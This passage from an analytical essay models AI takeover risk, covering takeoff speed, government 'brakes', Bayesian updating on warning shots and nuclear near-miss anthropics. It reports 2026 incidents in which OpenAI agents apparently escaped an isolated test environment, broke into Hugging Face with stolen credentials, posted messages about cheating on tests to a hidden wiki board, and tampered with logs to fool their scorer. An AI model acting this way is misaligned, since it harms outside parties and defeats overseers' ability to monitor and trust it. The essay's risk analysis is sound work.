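The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, giving them a combined probability of 42 percent against his 21 percent. But they gave the fourth and fifth steps together 1.25 percent, about a twentieth of his 26 percent. Most of the disagreement about whether AI will take power from humanity therefore concerns what happens after people have built unsafe systems. Some of it may be about correction, but it could also be about how capable the systems would be or how hard it is to take over the world.

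Multiplying the superforecasters' answers for each step gives about 0.2 percent, but their direct estimate of the whole argument was 1 percent. This may be because people estimating a step often fail to imagine that all the earlier ones have happened, and so treat the steps as less closely related than they are. The discrepancy doesn't prove this, because the figures are medians, and the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products.

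Takeoff speed is one reason the steps are related. Suppose, using invented numbers that fit Carlsmith's, that the fourth step happens in 55 percent of slow takeoffs and 80 percent of fast ones. If 60 percent of takeoffs are slow, the overall probability of the fourth step is 65 percent, which matches his figure. But among the cases where the fourth step happens, 51 percent are slow, because people have corrected a larger share of the slow ones. If the fifth step then has a 25 percent chance in a slow takeoff and 55 percent in a fast one, its overall probability is about 40 percent, which also matches his figure. A forecaster who still assumed that 60 percent were slow would get 37 percent.

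That mistake would lower the final estimate only from about 5.1 to 4.8 percent. The error would be larger if speed affected each step more, or if people had more steps at which to correct the problem. Combining the steps wouldn't necessarily solve this, since Carlsmith notes that estimating the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to happen.

Nate Soares also objects that breaking catastrophe into a chain of necessary steps makes it look unlikely, when survival may be the outcome that requires many things to go right. Carlsmith tried wording the argument in terms of survival and got similar results, but he doubted that this removed much bias because he was already used to the original version. The worked example has a similar weakness, since it can make survival look like the default, which a brake only makes more likely. If survival requires both a brake and successful use of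 the extra time, the 5 percent risk after a brake may be much too low.

### When forecasts answer different questions

Confusing baseline speed with realised speed can make it look as though slow takeoffs cause warnings when they don't. Suppose there are 100 takeoffs, 40 with a slow baseline and 60 with a fast one. Half of each group has warning shots, so baseline speed has no effect on warnings. But in half of the fast takeoffs with warnings, the response slows development enough to make the takeoff slow.

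| Realised speed | Takeoffs | With warnings | Share with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 55 | 35 | 64% |
| Fast | 45 | 15 | 33% |

When takeoffs are grouped by how they turned out, the slow ones have warnings almost twice as often as the fast ones, but the warnings made 15 of those takeoffs slow. A forecaster who used the 64 and 33 percent as the effect of baseline speed, and then added a brake, would count the response link twice, first as a warning link and then as the brake.

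The forecaster could also easily count the benefit of a slow takeoff twice. Many people think slow takeoffs are safer partly because society will have time to respond. If her 30 percent risk for a slow takeoff already includes that response, she shouldn't lower it again for the brake. People brake in 40 percent of her slow takeoffs, so for the average to be 30 percent, the risk without a brake would have to be about 47 percent. That is almost as high as in a fast takeoff, so nearly all of the safety advantage came from the response. If she applied the brake again, she would get a total risk of 32 percent instead of about 38.

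Published forecasts can differ in the same way. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its future forecasts would assume that AI advances "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government action to slow it down. It acknowledged that it had been unclear about this before. Its supplementary materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but its forecasters hadn't thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group's dates are therefore close to baseline forecasts, but not entirely, because one of its methods compares actual progress with its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and actual progress includes the effect of any response so far.

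The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of what will happen, so its dates should include any slowdown the panelists expect. The median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60 percent chance that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. These forecasts are about different milestones, so they would differ even under the same conditions. But the gap could also be partly because the panel allowed for political resistance, which the AI Futures Project deliberately leaves out. Forecasters on platforms such as Metaculus also usually predict when something will happen, so their forecasts are closer in kind to the panel's.

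Suppose two forecasters agree that a milestone would take four years at full speed, and that there is a 40 percent chance of a response that doubles the time. One reports four years, assuming no slowdown. The other reports 5.6 years, the average when the possible slowdown is included. The midpoint of the two figures would count only half of the expected slowdown and match neither forecast. Likewise, one person could hold both views in the worked example, that the risk is 38 percent without a brake and 32 percent with one.

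A separate forecast for each level of response is often more useful. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under his most ambitious plan and 75 percent if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort to prevent one. These are one researcher's judgements, and his plans include safety research as well as slower development, so slower development alone doesn't explain the difference. Readers who disagree with him about politics can still use his estimates and assign the plans different probabilities.

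### How a forecast can change the outcome

A forecast can affect the response it predicts. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel's view that, if progress is gradual and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice well before it becomes catastrophic and will hopefully not continue regardless. This expectation is reasonable, but if governments treat it as a reason to wait, they may not have drafted a law, trained inspectors or reached an agreement with other countries by the time the warning comes.

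Suppose the forecaster assumed that governments would prepare when she put the chance of a brake in slow takeoffs at 50 percent. She publishes a total risk of 32 percent, which is correct under that assumption, and explains that warnings will probably come first. Her forecast leads officials to put off preparing, which makes the assumption false and lowers the chance of a brake to 20 percent. The total risk rises to 35 percent.

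An alarming forecast can have the opposite effect. Suppose people prepare in proportion to the risk they hear about, so that s, the chance of a brake, is one and a half times the published risk. If she publishes 38 percent, s becomes 57 percent and the actual risk falls to about 31 percent. If she then publishes 31 percent, people prepare a little less and the risk rises to 32 percent. Only a forecast of about 32 percent remains accurate after people react to it. In practice she wouldn't know how strongly people react, and a frightening forecast might make companies or countries race instead of preparing.

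Forecasts with stated conditions are less vulnerable to this. "The risk is 38 percent if nobody slows down" stays true whether or not people respond, and it doesn't suggest that a response will happen on its own. A forecaster could also estimate how likely a slowdown is if governments prepare now and how likely it is if they wait, which would make the dependence a reason to act rather than relax. Advocates of a halt to frontier development also argue against waiting for a warning shot, because they think it quite plausible that none will prompt an adequate response.

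### Which kinds of catastrophe become more likely

Counting the brake changes the relative weight of different dangers and different takeoff speeds. Misalignment means that AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm. In an accident, a system fails even though it has no harmful aims and no malicious user. Structural risk comes from competition and other pressures that lead to disaster without any one person or system being at fault, as when people gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't take back control.

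These dangers differ in how often they give usable warnings. Accidents are often visible and fairly easy to trace, so people have a good chance of preventing a larger one. Misuse can be just as visible, but people may blame the attacker and leave AI development alone. Misaligned systems may hide their aims, and structural risks may never produce a single event alarming enough to prompt a response. The next table divides the 38 percent from the worked example among the four kinds and applies the brake unevenly. The division is a guess, chosen to make the totals match.

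| Kind of risk | Without a brake | With a brake | Share of the total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 20% | 18.3% | 53% → 58% |
| Misuse | 6% | 5.0% | 16% → 16% |
| Accidents | 5% | 1.9% | 13% → 6% |
| Structural | 7% | 6.5% | 18% → 21% |
| Total | 38% | 31.7% | |

Every kind of risk falls, but the share due to accidents drops by more than half, while the shares due to misalignment and structural risk rise. Misalignment's share rises partly because misalignment accounts for most of the risk in fast takeoffs, where the brake rarely works. In slow takeoffs, people correct clumsy systems more often than deceptive ones, so the misalignment that remains is harder to detect.

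In a survey, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had most likely happened. On average, the researchers gave 16 percent to a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, 34 percent to two slower ways of losing control, 26 percent to war and misuse, and about a quarter to everything else. If they had ignored the brake, applying the one from the worked example would raise the sudden takeover's share of the three loss-of-control scenarios from 32 to 41 percent. But some of them had probably already allowed for people's responses, so adjusting their answers would count the brake twice.

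## What does seeing a warning shot, or seeing none, tell us?

A visible AI failure is evidence of danger, but a lack of failures is much weaker evidence of safety. People would see few failures if AI systems were easy to align, but they would also see few if the danger arrived suddenly or stayed hidden until it was too late to respond.

### Updating on a failure and on silence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. A forecaster multiplies her prior probability for each possibility by the chance of what she then observed if that possibility were true, and scales the results to add up to 100 percent. Suppose she considers three possibilities and waits a few years to see whether a serious visible failure happens. The numbers in this example are invented.

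| Possibility | Probability beforehand | Chance of a visible failure | Probability after a failure | Probability after no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is gradual and alignment is easy | 40% | 30% | 27% | 51% |
| Progress is gradual and alignment is hard | 30% | 90% | 60% | 5% |
| The danger is sudden or hidden | 30% | 20% | 13% | 44% |

The probability that alignment is hard and a failure occurs is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The corresponding probabilities for the other two cases are 0.12 and 0.06, so the overall chance of a failure is 0.45. Seeing a failure therefore raises the probability that alignment is hard from 30 percent to 0.27 / 0.45, or 60 percent.

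A failure therefore doubles the probability that progress is gradual and alignment is hard. A period without a failure almost rules that possibility out, but it barely helps to distinguish the best case, in which alignment is easy, from the worst, in which the danger is sudden or hidden. The chance of seeing no failure is 70 percent in the best case and 80 percent in the worst. A second such period, of the same length and independent of the first, wouldn't help much either. The probabilities would then be 50 percent for easy alignment and 49 percent for sudden or hidden danger.

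A forecaster who ignores the possibility of sudden or hidden danger will be far too reassured by a period without warning shots. If she considers only easy and hard alignment, in the same proportions as before, one such period raises her probability of easy alignment from 57 to 90 percent.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each cell gives the probabilities of easy alignment, hard alignment, and sudden or hidden danger, in that order.

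| Change to the example | After a failure | After no failure |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 27%, 60%, 13% | 51%, 5%, 44% |
| Failures are 70% likely even if alignment is easy | 46%, 44%, 10% | 31%, 8%, 62% |
| Failures are 60% likely if the danger is sudden or hidden | 21%, 47%, 32% | 65%, 7%, 28% |
| People notice only half of all failures | 27%, 60%, 13% | 44%, 21%, 35% |
| The forecaster starts at 20%, 30% and 50% | 14%, 63%, 23% | 25%, 5%, 70% |

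The results depend on how much more likely a failure is if alignment is hard than if it is easy. If failures would be common even with easy alignment, seeing one is only weak evidence that alignment is hard. If people overlook half of all failures, seeing none no longer comes close to ruling out hard alignment.

Failures do get overlooked. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been using an obscure German wiki as a message board since May 2026. The agents left roughly 18,000 messages, some about ways to cheat on their tests, and months passed before anyone reported it. A forecaster who took the lack of reports that June as evidence of good behaviour would have been wrong.

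### Why a failure can lower the risk of catastrophe

A failure can make a forecaster more worried about AI but less worried about catastrophe, because it reveals a problem while people can still respond. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent if alignment is easy, 40 percent if progress is gradual and alignment is hard, and 50 percent if the danger is sudden or hidden. Suppose also that people respond to a failure in a way that lowers the 40 percent to 15 percent but doesn't change the other two.

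| | Alignment is hard, or the danger is sudden or hidden | Catastrophe, if people respond to a failure | Catastrophe, if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | 60% | 21% | 28% |
| After a failure | 73% | 16% | 31% |
| After no failure | 49% | 25% | 25% |

If people respond to failures, seeing one raises the chance that AI is dangerous from 60 to 73 percent but lowers the chance of catastrophe from 21 to 16 percent. Seeing no failure makes AI look safer but raises the chance of catastrophe, because people have had no warning if AI is in fact dangerous.

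The forecaster's estimate beforehand is the average of her two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is (0.45 × 16 + 0.55 × 25 is about 21). So she can't consistently expect her estimate to fall whether or not she sees a failure. If she does expect that, she should lower her estimate now.

Seeing a failure should lower our estimate of the chance of catastrophe only if the response to it is also strong. In the example, the response must cut the risk from 40 percent to below about 30 percent. The pauses of 2026 probably delayed frontier AI by less than a month, which by itself seems too little to cut the risk by a quarter. Better security and outside evaluators might reduce it more.

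A response is also more useful if people can find out what went wrong. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. Engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers, by contrast, usually retrain a misbehaving system until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it.

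This comparison seems right about an AI system's aims but less so about the barriers around it. OpenAI could find and close the gaps that let its agents reach the internet, much as engineers replace bad wiring. Finding out why the agents tried to get through is much harder.

### Are near misses reassuring?

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks the many near misses with nuclear weapons may be slightly reassuring, although people usually take near misses as a sign of how lucky the world has been. He explained why in a podcast by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*.

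In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg starts with the long peace. He calculates that if every year has the same unknown chance of nuclear war, and all values of that chance are equally likely at first, then 70 years without a nuclear war give an average estimate of about 1.4 percent a year. But if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be around to do the calculation. People can only look back on a history they survived, which is an observer selection effect.

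This effect should also change how many near misses survivors find in their past. Suppose that half of all decades contain a nuclear crisis. If a crisis kills everyone 90 percent of the time, then out of 100 possible next decades, 50 are calm, 5 contain a crisis that people survive, and 45 end in extinction. Survivors therefore find a crisis in only one decade in eleven. If a crisis kills everyone just 1 percent of the time, survivors find one in almost half of their decades. People would therefore expect to see many near misses in their past if near misses rarely turn into war.

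Sandberg also argues that a war would have been deadliest when the arsenals were largest, so a strong selection effect would leave survivors with very few near misses from the height of the Cold War. The record shows roughly the opposite, and he infers that false alarms rarely lead to a launch. In 1983, for instance, Soviet computers reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not confirm it.

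He calls this "weirdly reassuring" but also "a very weak update", and he wouldn't cite it in disarmament talks. But in a simple model from his written notes, where the world moves at random between levels of tension, survivors see tension ease more often than it really does, so their estimates of the risk may be too low. The size of the error depends on how often the most dangerous level leads to war, which nobody can determine from a history without such a war. In the podcast, he guessed that correcting the error would less than double the estimate.

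In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) argues that survivors don't need to correct their estimates of how often deadly events happen. Survival is evidence that such events are rare, but for survivors the true rate is probably higher than the observed one. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel. He imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would exist whatever happened here. She and an Earthling would have the same evidence about Earth, so they should reach the same estimate.

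If Thomas is right, there is a simpler reason to find near misses reassuring. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes the podcaster Julia Galef, who would have given many of the near misses a 25 percent chance of leading to war, but noticed that peace would be very surprising after so many risks of that size. If ten near misses each had a 25 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of peace would be only 6 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, it would be 90 percent. Someone who initially thought the 25 percent and 1 percent figures equally likely should be about 94 percent confident in the 1 percent figure after ten near misses without a war.

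But this is reassuring only about the last step, from false alarm to war. People who already knew there had been no war and then learn of the near misses find out both that false alarms are common and that they rarely lead to war, so their estimate of the total risk may hardly change.

The argument carries over to AI poorly. Observer selection has no role yet, because people would have survived to record every AI failure so far, however it turned out. The simpler version infers how often the last step before catastrophe fails, so it needs many events that reached that step and were stopped there. The attack on Hugging Face was not one of them. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and there is no sign that they were about to do anything that could have led to extinction.

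A few cautious agents also offer little protection when any one of many can cause harm. Petrov could stop the warning by himself because it had to pass through him. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* (2026), a report by outside researchers on the Hugging Face attack, describes an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, but about 700 others joined in.

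The record is also short, and AI systems change quickly. After one year without a catastrophe, Sandberg's calculation gives an average estimate of 33 percent for the yearly chance of one, which mostly reflects his starting assumption. The calculation also treats that chance as constant, although more capable systems may fail more dangerously. Near misses with AI would be reassuring in Sandberg's sense if systems that could do enormous harm kept trying to do it and the same safeguard kept stopping them.

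### What the failures of 2026 are evidence of

The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic were serious and visible, so the probability of gradual progress with hard alignment would be about 60 percent according to the first table. The second failure was likely once the first had happened, because both companies were training similar agents with similar methods and giving them similar tests. Treating the failures as independent would therefore wrongly raise the probability to 84 percent.

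The failures are evidence for gradual danger over sudden danger. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that observers called the July attack the first real case of losing control of an AI system, and that its immediate consequences were limited. People who expect gradual progress predicted that systems would cause limited harm before they could cause a catastrophe. People who expect a sudden jump can also explain the attack, but they had less reason to expect it.

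We learn much less about hidden danger from the failures, because weaker systems may fail in public even if a later one hides its aims perfectly. For example, we can split the 30 percent for sudden or hidden danger equally between the two. We keep the chance of a visible failure at 20 percent if the danger is sudden, but raise it to 80 percent if it is hidden.

| Possibility | Beforehand | After a failure |
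|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress, easy alignment | 40% | 22% |
| Gradual progress, hard alignment | 30% | 50% |
| Sudden danger | 15% | 6% |
| Hidden danger | 15% | 22% |

A warning shot now is evidence that danger is less likely to arrive suddenly and more likely to be hidden. It gives us reason to expect more warning shots, but not to expect one from the most dangerous system.

Visible failures are also a biased sample. Sandberg's notes retell the story of Abraham Wald, a statistician who advised on where to armour bombers in the Second World War. He recommended armouring the places where returning planes had no bullet holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Likewise, investigators can study only the misbehaviour that somebody caught. Suppose a clumsy system and a skilful one each break the rules ten times, and people catch the clumsy one nine times and the skilful one once.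 Nine of the ten known cases would then involve the clumsy system.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that they tried to tamper with logs while trying to trick the program that scored their test. This fits Rohin Shah's expectation that people will see clumsy deception before they face skilful deception. The case is less reassuring because Hugging Face caught the agents before OpenAI did.

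### Should failures in tests count as much?

A failure in a test is weaker evidence about an AI system's aims than the same failure in ordinary use. OpenAI had told its models to find and exploit security flaws and had made them less likely to refuse, so even a system that is easy to align might have gone too far. If such a system has a 70 percent chance of failing, instead of 30 percent, a failure raises the probability of gradual progress with hard alignment from 30 percent to only 44 percent, and easy alignment remains slightly more likely.

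But the July attack was also a serious failure of containment. OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside an isolated environment and failed. The environment was a real safeguard, not part of the exercise, and the company the agents broke into had nothing to do with the test. The messages on the German wiki are similar evidence, since nobody had asked the agents to set up a message board there.

Further facts could settle how much weight the failures deserve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks investigators should answer, including whether the agents actively deceived people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. The attack is only modest evidence that alignment is hard if one faulty training run explains it, but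 strong evidence if the same behaviour keeps appearing under different training methods. METR also asks whether the behaviour emerged suddenly, which would help people judge how much warning to expect next time.

Outsiders don't yet have good answers to these questions. CBS News reports that the investigators had six days and limited records. The agents had also attacked OpenAI's own networks, but outside the period the records covered. A reader of the investigators' report complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

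### Reassuring and alarming readings

Some experts think the July attack was no cause for panic. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in KSAT's *AI models' breakout from human control brings a told-you-so moment* (2026) that the abilities that let a model attack computers also let it analyse threats and build defences. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, he argues that OpenAI emphasises how dangerous its technology is so that investors will think it is powerful. The journalist Higgins (2026) writes in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI failed to restrict the agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server.

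OpenAI's motives are a good reason to distrust its choice of words, but not to doubt that the attack happened, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI did. Higgins also denies that the agents were "hacking", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that they used stolen credentials.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to talk of a "rogue" AI. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that she thinks people are confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, the rule that tells a system in training how well it has done. This is a fair objection to describing the agents as rebels, and it helps explain the attack. But it doesn't make alignment look any easier, because a system that breaks into another company due to a faulty reward function is still misaligned.

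Others find the attack alarming mainly because of what may come next. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that more powerful agents are coming soon and that the world doesn't know how to build them safely. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, expects more autonomous cyberattacks if development continues as it is. Nate Soares took the attack as a warning not to make AI systems smarter. He told KSAT he wasn't sure it would wake up national security officials, but that if it didn't, perhaps the next one would. In terms of the earlier example, he thinks the failure has raised the probability of danger but doesn't yet know whether the response will lower the probability of catastrophe.

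Many of these people disagree more about which question the attack can help answer than about the attack itself. Thickstun is mostly discussing whether today's models are frightening, while Hobbhahn and Bengio are discussing whether developers will be able to control later ones. Someone could accept that the July attack was a badly contained test that did little harm and still think it is evidence that alignment is hard.

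*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If no more warning shots come in the next few years, that could be because developers have learned to align and contain their agents, or because the agents have learned to avoid getting caught.

Searching for hidden misbehaviour would help more than waiting. Suppose a search finds nothing if alignment is easy, but has a 60 percent chance of finding a problem in each of the other two cases. If the forecaster has seen no failures and the search also finds nothing, the probability of sudden or hidden danger falls from 44 to 25 percent, and the probability of easy alignment rises from 51 to 72 percent. The search would be less informative if much of the danger were sudden, because the dangerous system wouldn't exist yet when the search was done.
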